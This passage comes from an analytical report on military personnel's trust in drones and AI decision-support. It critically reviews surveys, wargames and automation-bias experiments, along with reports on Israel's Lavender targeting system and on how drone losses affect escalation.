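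Ten days later, the defence analyst Paul Scharre replied in Foreign Affairs with *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018). He accepted that drone pilots see the battlefield through a "soda straw", a sharp but narrow view that leaves out surroundings someone in a cockpit can see. He argued that better drones could remove many of the controllers' concerns, so the United States should build them instead of reconsidering its commitment to unmanned aircraft. But a wider view would not satisfy a controller who wants the pilot to share the danger, which is the part of the preference that the A-10 question revealed.

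Anderson and colleagues gave the most detailed criticism of the survey in April 2018. The nine critics included pilots of the Predator and Reaper, the large armed drones that the US Air Force flew by remote control. They objected that fires observers have no authority to direct air strikes, and that about half of the Marine controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft. A snowball sample may also gather friends who think alike, and the significance tests assume a random sample. The armed drones that respondents knew were all variants of one design, so their opinions might not apply to other unmanned aircraft.

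The preference may have been reasonable at the time. By their figures, Predators had received less than 4% as much training time per flight hour as fighter aircraft since September 2001. Controllers who preferred a fighter pilot may have noticed the difference. If so, their trust was fairly well calibrated, and training drone crews better would do more good than trying to persuade the controllers.

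Anderson and colleagues also compared the survey with what controllers did. In the later battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning so near friendly troops that the ground commander had to accept the risk explicitly. Some strikes landed within 25 metres of friendly troops. In Manbij in Syria, Predators and Reapers made about 40% of the coalition's strikes. Controllers were clearly willing to use these aircraft, and Macdonald and Schneider define trust as that willingness.

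These records don't show which aircraft controllers preferred. The Sirte figure is the share of Reaper strikes that were close to troops, not the share of all close strikes that Reapers made. If Reapers made 70 close strikes and crewed aircraft made 280, controllers would have used crewed aircraft for 80% of them. Controllers also have to choose from the aircraft available, and a Reaper's small missile may be the only weapon that can hit an enemy 30 metres away without killing friendly troops. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that capabilities drive the choice. The strike records are good evidence that a general preference for crewed aircraft didn't stop controllers from using drones, but they only weakly suggest that the preference had gone.

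They also report that Predators and Reapers made about 7% of the strikes in the campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and 9% in 2016, but had some part in 50,301 of 61,723 US Air Force strikes, or 81%. Usually they found or followed a target that another aircraft attacked. A controller who insisted on a crewed aircraft was therefore often still relying on a drone's view of the target, but the survey asked only who should release the weapon. The frigate's commander might likewise refuse to let an unmanned vessel fire on the boat, yet send a helicopter to attack it because of the label the unmanned vessel gave it.

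### What has changed since the survey

Macdonald and Schneider published their full study, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, in *Security Studies* in 2019. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) summarises it as finding that soldiers' preference depended on the risk of the operation, and that they wanted crewed aircraft when troops were under fire. The central finding held up in the debate, but it described opinions from 2014 and early 2015.

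The platforms have changed more than the evidence about them. The Hoover Institution, where Schneider is a fellow, now says the picture of drone war as expensive aircraft flown from across the globe is out of date, because cheap quadcopters, mines and missiles dominate in Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Schneider and Macdonald ask in their 2025 book why an American arsenal of remotely controlled aircraft was so ill-prepared to support Ukraine's war of small drones, in a passage quoted in a Studies in Intelligence review (2026). An infantry company with its own quadcopters may have no crewed alternative to prefer, and its troops may share a trench with the pilot, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about such a company. Some reluctance remains, however. In August 2026, Steckler listed cultural inertia among eight barriers to the US military's adoption of AI.

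### What naval officers rank and what they choose

A NATO research centre compared people's stated priorities with their choices more directly. *Exploring Trust in Unmanned Systems with the Maritime Unmanned System Trust Game* (De Rosa and Strode, 2022) describes a wargame about using unmanned systems at sea, mainly to hunt submarines. Military and civilian players with a background in naval operations and autonomy took part in three exercises over eight months. Before the game, each player ranked cards naming possible influences on trust, such as reliability, workload and the user's experience. As the threat in the scenario rose, the players chose which crewed or unmanned systems to deploy and reported which factors had affected each decision.

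In the card sorting, both military and civilian players ranked reliability and failure rate highest. This agrees with the meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, in which a robot's performance had the strongest link with trust. Civilians ranked predictability third and transparency (how far a system shows what it is doing and why) tenth, while military players ranked them thirteenth and fourteenth.

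The military players' ranking could cause trouble for a commander, because software that becomes less accurate at dusk is far safer if people can predict the drop. They also ranked the user's workload very low, although civilians ranked it highly. De Rosa and Strode found the low ranking worrying, because researchers have linked lighter workloads to the out-of-the-loop problem.

Once the scenario began, players cited different factors. Endurance and the user's situational awareness affected their decisions most. Military players also often mentioned the physical environment and how long a system took to deploy. Failure rate, which had tied for first in the card sorting, was now among the less influential factors. Transparency and predictability were among the factors both groups cited least. Players tended to combine crewed and unmanned vessels, and generally saw unmanned ones as less provocative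 because they are harder to detect.

The players' choices in the game are compatible with what they had said about failure rates. The cards were about what builds trust, while the game was about what decided a deployment. Endurance was not among the cards, so nobody could have ranked it first. Failure rate may also work as a minimum requirement. If every vessel on offer seems reliable enough, a player will choose between them on endurance, just as someone who cares most about safe brakes may choose between two new cars on price. De Rosa and Strode do not report how many people played, so it is unclear how much a few strong opinions affected the rankings.

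The change should still concern navies. If officers think about failure rates before an operation and endurance during it, they may keep using a vessel after conditions have made it unreliable. The frigate's commander could value reliability most and still leave the middle vessel on watch at dusk because its batteries will last all night.

### Officers, cadets and an imaginary machine

Lushenko ran an experiment to test which features of a military technology affect trust. In October 2023, nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare senior officers for high command, each read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that US Army forces use in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied randomly in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved. Officers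 rated their trust from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, comparing the average ratings for more and less precise versions, for example, shows how much precision mattered across many combinations of the other features.

| Feature in the description | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
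| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Under international regulation | 0.67 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust. Officers trusted fully autonomous systems even less when they carried out strikes. Trust did not clearly differ between ground, air and space platforms. That doesn't contradict the survey of air controllers, because Lushenko did not compare crewed and unmanned platforms.

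On average, the officers leaned slightly towards trust even in fully autonomous systems, although Lushenko emphasises their scepticism. Of the averages in the table, only the one for the most civilian deaths falls below 0.5, the middle of the scale. These averages combine the answers of officers who have few objections with those of officers like the one who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

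The descriptions also told officers the outcome, including how many civilians had died, before they gave a rating. Lee and See define trust as concerning an uncertain outcome, so the officers' answers about casualties may measure approval of a result more than trust in a machine. A commander deciding whether to rely on a vessel has to predict its errors, and the experiment did not test how well officers do this.

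The journal article presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as those in an escalating crisis. Lushenko's earlier summary of the same survey, which the Modern War Institute published in January 2024, was about partnering with AI on the battlefield. The summary's framing fits the survey better, because the officers read about a technology that army forces use in a war already under way. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards to AI in strategic decisions and on the battlefield, and suggests that researchers who doubt this repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

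Nearly 500 cadets in US officer training took the survey in November 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) observes that researchers often assume junior personnel will trust AI, and these cadets did trust it more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This could be sensible, since a system that makes more errors may still be worth using if it achieves enough. It could also cause friction in a chain of command if a junior officer passes on a report that the commander would consider too unreliable to act on.

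Both groups were convenience samples of people Lushenko could reach, and he doesn't claim that they represent the US military. Because he varied the features randomly, the results can still show which ones affected these people's ratings, but not how often officers in general would trust a particular drone. Officers also face no consequences for a wrong rating in a survey. Experiments on what military personnel do when a machine advises them are closer to an actual decision to trust one.

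### Soldiers with the machine in front of them

In 2020 a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out armed robotic combat vehicles, which soldiers controlled from inside another armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on live-fire exercises with four robot crews. Two crews reached the qualifying score in all seven engagements, another in six, and the least experienced crew in three.

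The soldiers' trust was much lower than these scores might suggest. On a scale from 1 to 7, the operators rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it at 3.50. Despite substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand that the vehicle could have done for them. The good scores are mainly evidence of what crews can do with a robot under manual control. A commander who saw only the scores might mistake them for evidence that the software works well.

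The soldiers seem to have had good reason to distrust the vehicles, which were early prototypes with technical faults. Safety rules also limited the vehicles' speed when they drove themselves. That limit alone could have led soldiers to take over the driving, so their behaviour doesn't measure distrust alone. The gunners rated the robots' autonomous abilities only 2.00 out of 7, although they had never used the self-driving function. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, the gunners' ratings repeat the operators' experience, and treating all eight people as independent sources would overstate the evidence.

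*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analyses four questionnaires about what would make soldiers rely on unmanned platforms. Mostly American soldiers answered them between December 2023 and September 2024, some after field exercises. Each questionnaire had between 10 and 140 respondents. Soldiers welcomed autonomous weapons as tools that could make them more effective, but did not regard them as teammates. They were more comfortable with machines that find and identify targets than with machines that attack. Many of their worries concerned batteries, weather and lost connections, so they could still distrust a machine with excellent software.

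In free-text answers, soldiers said a system must tell friend from foe correctly at least 90% of the time, and some wanted 100% for friendly troops and civilians. One of Lushenko's officers similarly wanted more than 95% accuracy from an unsupervised strike system. These figures don't account for how rare the targets are. In the strait, where 2% of boats are hostile, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of both hostile and harmless boats would still be wrong about 72% of the boats it flagged. A soldier who asks for 95% accuracy probably expects far fewer false alarms than that.

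In the two smallest questionnaires, with 22 and 10 respondents, soldiers said how confident an AI must be in its own report before they would act on it. Their average answer was 70–80%. Under the rule that weighs a missed threat against a needless response, a 75% threshold makes sense if a needless response is three times as bad as a miss. That threshold may suit a decision to fire, but it would be far too high for sending a camera to look at a boat. The soldiers may also have assumed that an AI reporting 75% confidence is right 75% of the time, which would need testing.

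Mezzacappa and colleagues warn that their questions invited abstract speculation, and recommend asking soldiers about specific systems after they have used them. Among the soldiers, decision-makers most valued using a weapon themselves in varied and difficult conditions, followed by accounts from soldiers who had done so. They also wanted results from independent tests. Other soldiers' accounts can reveal problems that a test didn't cover, but a test with a thousand known targets gives a much better estimate of the error rate than a colleague's memory of a month's use.

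Operators who say they trust a drone may also mean something different from what a commander needs to know. Navickienė (2026), in *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces*, interviewed six people in Lithuania who had operated drones. They talked about a stable video signal, control range, the weather and the maker's name. They felt safer knowing that the aircraft would return automatically if it lost contact, and their trust fell most when something went wrong in an unexpected, critical situation. Six interviews can't show how common these views are, but an operator could hold all of them without ever having checked whether the software's labels were right. If the frigate's commander asks only whether the operator trusts the middle vessel, the operator may say yes because the video is steady and the vessel always returns.

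## What military personnel do when a machine advises them

An operator's opinion of the middle vessel doesn't determine what the operator will do when its software labels a boat "suspect". In four studies published since 2023, researchers tested decisions like this by giving military problems and a machine's advice to more than 11,000 people, about 2,300 of them military personnel or cadets. Participants deferred to the machine less than many critics of military AI had feared. Yet Israeli intelligence officers have described approving targets in Gaza in about 20 seconds each.

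### Errors of commission and omission

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, defines two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. An error of commission is following a system's recommendation despite evidence against it. The frigate's commander would make this error by boarding a "suspect" boat while the video shows its crew hauling nets. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The commander would make this one by leaving the northern entrance unwatched because no symbol appears there, while a hostile boat slips through.

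But a wrong decision doesn't prove bias. Given the consequences assumed earlier, the commander would be right to board all 67 boats that set off an alert in the strait, even though 49 were harmless. Similarly, ignoring a bad machine isn't algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice known to be at least as good as the alternative. To diagnose either problem, a researcher needs to know how accurate the advice is and how well people perform without it.

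The experiments are relevant to unmanned platforms because a drone's video often reaches a commander as a software recommendation. RUSI describes an Israeli directorate that builds targets from drone footage and other intelligence. According to the NZ Herald, Israeli software also estimates how many civilians are in an area, using mobile phone signals and image recognition on drone footage.

The studies differ from the frigate commander's situation in other ways. In three of the four, participants could look at the aircraft or person in question, whereas the commander may see only a symbol. They also worked alone, with no operator to telephone, and knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

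### The aircraft test

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then identified ten more, the last five of which were harder.

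In most rounds, an adviser proposed an identification after participants answered, and they could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time, and more often when the adviser was well tested. Human advisers were more persuasive than algorithms when both were well tested, but less persuasive when both were still in testing. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed about 18% of their answers after advice from an algorithm, compared with over 25% for people who had got them all wrong. This difference is sensible, since people who can do the task need less advice.

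Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how a person's background in AI affected these changes. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a score from 0 to 1. The estimated chance of changing an answer after an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their account, novices are wary of AI, people with some background rely on it too much, and those with the most background know when to check it.

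The curve measures how often people changed their answers, which isn't the same as over-reliance because it includes both corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers. A separate analysis gives better evidence about calibration. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that were corrections rose from about half to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

The fall at the top of the curve is also less certain than it looks. The percentages come from a fitted equation, and working through it shows that 16% corresponds to a score of 1. The highest score in the study's summary is 0.86, which corresponds to about 19%, almost the same as for complete novices. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, and the curve peaks at 0.42, so most were on the rising part of the curve. The unadjusted averages do decline at higher scores, so some fall is plausible,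 but few participants scored high enough to show it.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will go on to command soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers looked for automation bias only among the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against the picture. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but that the two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, about 44% and 45%. They conclude that aversion to AI advice was far more common than automation bias, and that whatever made cadets less likely to follow wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept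 correct advice.

Both pairs of percentages use a misleading denominator. The paper describes counting cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public, match the number of all easier trials with AI advice. Each cadet saw five easier aircraft, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 cadet trials would be expected. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, participants had wrong advice to follow in only about half of those trials, and correct advice to reject in only the other half.

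| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Approximate share of correct-advice trials | 89% | 90% |

The correction roughly doubles the rates of following wrong advice, but cadets still followed it less than half as often as the public. The 8.3% and 18.2% estimates come from Kahn and colleagues' own analysis of wrong-advice trials, which also adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

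The figures for aversion fail the same check. If all 229 cases were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in about 89% of the trials with correct advice. Guessing would have been wrong only half the time, and the cadets had been right 77% of the time during practice. The count therefore appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to change it. In an example screen in the paper, an analyst calls an aircraft "friendly" after the participant has done the same. The 44% and 45% can't be used as rates of aversion, so the study leaves open whether cadets are better or worse than the public at accepting good advice.

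That gap matters because a cadet who ignored all advice would never follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues have some evidence that the cadets were more discerning. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested rather than still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the young, educated members of the public.

It is less clear why the cadets resisted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The curve from the earlier study doesn't explain the result well. The cadets' average AI background score was 0.41, close to the point where the fitted curve peaks, so the curve would predict that they changed their answers often. (This comparison is rough because the two studies calculated the score slightly differently.) AI background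 also didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice in the combined data.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five aircraft are too few to measure skill well, so the adjustment may not have removed the full effect of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, and the public had taken the test earlier, in 2022, before three years of rapid growth in the use of AI.

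If training in AI protects people, the navy can provide it to the frigate's commander. But if skill at the underlying task protects them, the commander may be quite vulnerable, because someone who sees only a symbol can't inspect an aircraft's wings or tail.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested people on a task closer to a commander's decision. They built a replica of a real decision-support system for military targeting and used it in two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes.

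*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference, and the study found no evidence of automation bias.

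A small, constant difference in trust could produce this pattern without any special dislike of software in deadly cases. Suppose an officer thinks that a target proposed by a human is genuine 80% of the time and one proposed by software 70% of the time. Hitting a genuine target is worth 100 units to the officer, who approves a strike if its expected value exceeds the expected civilian harm. If the expected harm is 50 units, the officer approves both proposals. If it is 75 units, the officer approves only the human's proposal, because its expected value is 80 units and the software's is 70. The difference in trust is the same in both cases but changes the decision only in the second.

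The comparison with human advice also limits what the study can show about over-reliance. If only half of all proposed strikes deserved approval, and officers approved 80% of those proposed by a human and 70% of those proposed by software, they would appear averse to the software while still approving too many of its strikes. To establish automation bias in the sense of following bad advice, the researchers would need to include proposals they knew to be wrong and count how many participants approved them.

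According to a reader's summary below Bruce Schneier's blog post about the study, *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data behind each proposal. According to the study's abstract, such explanations reduce aversion and encourage more thoughtful evaluation. Reduced aversion is an improvement only if the software's advice deserves as much weight as a human officer's. A convincing explanation for a wrong target could reduce aversion just as well.

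The study is still the strongest evidence of how military personnel respond to a machine that proposes targets. It has a large sample, its participants belong to a military that uses such systems, and it contradicts the common assumption that personnel will accept whatever a machine proposes. Shereshevsky urges caution because it is a single study, and he calls for research into the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

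### Australian cadets and labels on a video

Australian researchers tested whether people would use a machine's labels at all. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes simulations with 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting colleagues 500 metres away, a job closer to the operator's than to the commander's. In each of twelve clips, a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainee could click to shoot, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those from image-recognition software, and others had none.

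The first 54 trainees made the right decision 77.6% of the time, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for the other 27. Those 27 made the right decision 69.4% of the time, and the labels still had no significant effect.

Judging by their decisions, trainees overestimated how much the labels affected them. When the footage was blurred, they said correct labels had helped them in 37.7% of cases and incorrect labels had hindered them in 45.2%. They also called 22.1% of the incorrect labels helpful, probably because those labels agreed with their own mistakes. Even a sincere report from an operator that a label helped is therefore poor evidence that it did.

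The blurred test was too small to rule out a useful effect, with only about 54 decisions per type of label in each of its two settings. If correct labels had raised the rate of right decisions from 70% to 80%, a test of that size would usually not have detected the increase.

Disregarding the labels may also have been good judgement. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and half the labels were wrong by design. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. People who are right more than two-thirds of the time on their own have little to gain from labels that are right half the time, so the result is not evidence of algorithm aversion.

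A dependable label could have greatly helped trainees judge people carrying unusually shaped cameras. When the footage was clear but the label was wrong, trainees made the right decision an estimated 94% of the time if a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32% if the person carried such a camera, according to the study's model. They would therefore have shot most of the people holding cameras. Advocates of image recognition hope to prevent this kind of error, but a gunner would first have to trust the software enough to hesitate.

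Dobos and colleagues suggest that people may simply prefer their own eyes to a machine whose workings they can't see. An operator ashore watching the suspect boat on video may therefore overrule the machine's label. The commander sees only the label, so can't overrule it for the same reason.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Accounts from Gaza seem to contradict all this. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a system that marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. An extract in Longreads (2024) reports that early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check the reasons or the raw intelligence behind each name. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on a target, only to make sure the person was a man.

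UPI (2024) quotes an intelligence officer who told The Guardian much the same, including the 20-second figure, and who handled dozens of targets a day. These reports may not be independent, because +972 shared its accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The 20-second figure that many outlets repeated could therefore come from a single officer.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the description. In a response to The Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A spokesman quoted by UPI said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it. In a later statement, the IDF said the claim that its systems select targets autonomously is "completely false".

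The two accounts differ partly because the IDF's statements describe what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. Officers could follow a rule requiring two approvals and still give both very quickly. But accounts from a few anonymous officers can't establish how a whole army behaved. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. That would shift responsibility to the commanders, but it wouldn't show how long anyone spent on a target. RUSI also urges caution in discussing what Israel's military AI can do and what role it plays.

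Whether 20 seconds is long enough depends on what someone has to check. The Australian clips also lasted about 20 seconds, and some trainees found them slow because they only needed to see what a person was holding. Twenty seconds is also enough to confirm that a target is male, but not to read the evidence that he is a combatant. If the officer's account is accurate, the officer checked that targets were male but accepted Lavender's main claim, that they were combatants, without examining it.

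### Why the experiments and the accounts might differ

Time pressure probably explains some of the difference. In the aircraft test, participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often on the harder aircraft. But those rounds combined time limits with hidden features, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. It is also far too small to make cautious people accept advice without checking it. None of the four studies kept people under pressure for hours.

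Volume is a more natural explanation for quick approvals when a system produces thousands of names, but it forces them only if an army also decides to strike quickly or to assign few people to the checking. An Israeli officer quoted in The Conversation said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted below Schneier's post, puts Lavender's output at more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. But reviewing 37,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which twenty analysts working eight hours a day could finish in under six weeks. At 20 seconds each, an officer with sixty targets a day would spend only 20 minutes on them.

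The pace of strikes doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. According to Georgia Tech (2026), which quotes The Washington Post, US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, partly thanks to AI. That averages one every 86 seconds, but planners could have examined many of those targets weeks earlier, and several teams could have worked at once.

A larger number of recommendations can also increase destruction, even if officers are sceptical of each one. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with software that could propose 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the human-found targets and only 40% of the software's, approved strikes would still rise from 80 a year to 7,300. The law of war allows attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and he argues that a shortage of known targets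 used to restrain armies in practice. His argument is theoretical, but it shows how officers could display algorithm aversion in an experiment and still approve far more bombing in a war.

*Orders* fit the accounts from Gaza best. If the army did tell officers that they could adopt the lists without checking, those who did so were following a policy, whatever they privately thought of the software. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that senior leaders are then at fault. Participants in the experiments received no such instruction and were free to reject the machine's advice, so their caution is weak evidence of how people behave when their superiors have already decided how much to trust the machine. The IDF's account of its directives contradicts this explanation, and only the orders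 themselves and records of approvals could settle the matter.

A reader of Schneier's post suggested that being observed may have made participants in the Israeli study more careful than they would be on an ordinary shift. General caution would lower approvals of human and software proposals alike, so it can't by itself explain why participants preferred the human ones. They might have been especially careful with the software if they guessed the purpose of the study or knew of the criticism of Lavender. Officers at war are observed too, but a superior who counts approved targets encourages different behaviour from a researcher who studies judgement.

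The *accuracy of the advice* may matter as much as any of these. In the aircraft and Australian tests, the machine was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Users of a good system have few reasons to stay alert, so tests with frequently wrong advice may underestimate how readily a commander would accept a rare mistake from a vessel whose advice has been right all month.

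### What the machine does not mention

The studies offer almost no evidence about errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for them, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. The Australian clips without labels don't provide this evidence either, since a video with no labelling software differs from one in which the software has run and detected nothing. Nor does the Israeli study, whose participants judged strikes that a person or a machine had already proposed.

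An officer can be wary of a machine's recommendations and still trust that it has missed nothing important. In Gaza, an officer might scrutinise a proposed target but accept the machine's estimate that no civilians are nearby. If that estimate comes from drone footage and phone signals, it may miss a family sheltering in a basement with their phones off. The strike would then seem likely to do little harm, and the Israeli participants were less averse to software when expected harm was low.

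Researchers could test for such errors by having personnel search drone video with and without software that usually marks people or boats correctly but occasionally misses one. If those with the software overlooked more of the people or boats it missed than those without it, the difference would measure the harm caused by the software's failure to mark them.

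## How having no crew aboard changes the options commanders weigh

Because the middle vessel has no crew, the commander could use it to block the suspect boat's path even if its camera were broken. The cost units used earlier show how much this matters. An attack on the tanker costs 100 units. Suppose that a blocking vessel stops half of all attacks but is destroyed each time it does, and that blocking a harmless boat costs 2 units. Losing a crewed patrol boat costs 90 units, and losing the unmanned vessel costs 5. If p is the probability that the boat is hostile, blocking is worthwhile when

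p × 0.5 × (100 − cost of losing the blocking vessel) > (1 − p) × 2

Sending the patrol boat is justified only if p is above about 29%, while 4% is enough to justify sending the unmanned vessel. A daytime alert puts p at 27%, so the commander would hold back the patrol boat but send the unmanned vessel. That decision is sound given these figures, but 73 of every 100 boats blocked after such alerts would be harmless, and their crews would encounter a naval vessel that would otherwise have stayed away.

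### More confrontations or milder ones

Some researchers therefore expect unmanned platforms to cause more confrontations. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. *Weird Birds* (Schulman, 2018) reports interviews with people who had advised senior US policymakers, mostly under President Obama. One said that drones allowed missions the government might not otherwise have undertaken. Another described them as the easy answer to every problem. These recollections show how drones entered discussions in Washington, but they don't establish how many extra missions resulted.

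The opposing argument is that losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate than losing people. A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone more easily, because there is no prisoner or funeral to explain. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Game of Drones*, combines the two arguments: drones make clashes more frequent but less intense. Whether they make serious escalation more common overall depends on which effect is larger:

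serious escalations = number of incidents × share of incidents that escalate

### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the second argument on 28 national security practitioners with military experience, whom he randomly assigned to seven teams. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia used a missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over a US ally. Each team played a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

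| Recommendation | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

The result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three in the crewed games. But seven games are too few to estimate how large the effect is.

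The teams' discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But no team ignored the loss. One moved later flights away from the border, while another planned to escort drones with fighter jets and threatened strikes if Katunia fired again. The escorts would have put pilots back within range of the missiles. Teams that had lost a crew also tried to limit escalation. One overruled a member who wanted to position forces before using any, but then chose to hit only a single missile site, from allied airspace.

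The games compared the loss of a drone with the loss of a crewed aircraft and four deaths, so they couldn't separate the effect of having no crew from the effect of the deaths. The drone was also old, and one player joked that Katunia was helping the United States retire its older drones. It was cheaper too. A Predator cost just over $4 million and an MC-12 $17 million.

Lin-Greenberg addressed the first problem with a survey experiment on 158 US military officers. They read about a similar shootdown and chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. In the versions with a crewed aircraft, the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. On average, officers chose stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than of a drone, even when the pilot survived. Perhaps they thought that firing at a crewed aircraft showed a willingness to kill, whatever happened to the pilot.

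In both studies, Americans responded to a single loss, and no opponent reacted to their choice. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones. Restraint may also encourage more attacks. He reports that another of his wargames showed leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation.

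### Willingness to send, shoot and retaliate

A survey from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered both sides of such a confrontation. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes how, in 2016, it questioned 259 Americans and 263 Indians through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, as well as 656 people recruited as experts, 48% of whom had some military service. Respondents imagined that their country or a close ally was in a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. They said whether they approved of

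- sending the aircraft into the disputed territory, with a 50% chance of losing them;
- shooting down the other country's aircraft there;
- shooting down the rival's next military plane, crewed or not, after losing one of their own.

All three groups were more willing to send drones. The headline figures in AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* are probably the experts'. Among the American public, 52% approved of sending drones. The CNAS report says approval "dropped by 10 percent" for crewed aircraft, but it also calls the 27-point gap on the second question "much smaller". The first gap must be well over 27 points, so "by" is probably a misprint for "to".

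| Share approving | Headline: drones | Headline: crewed | US public: drones | US public: crewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
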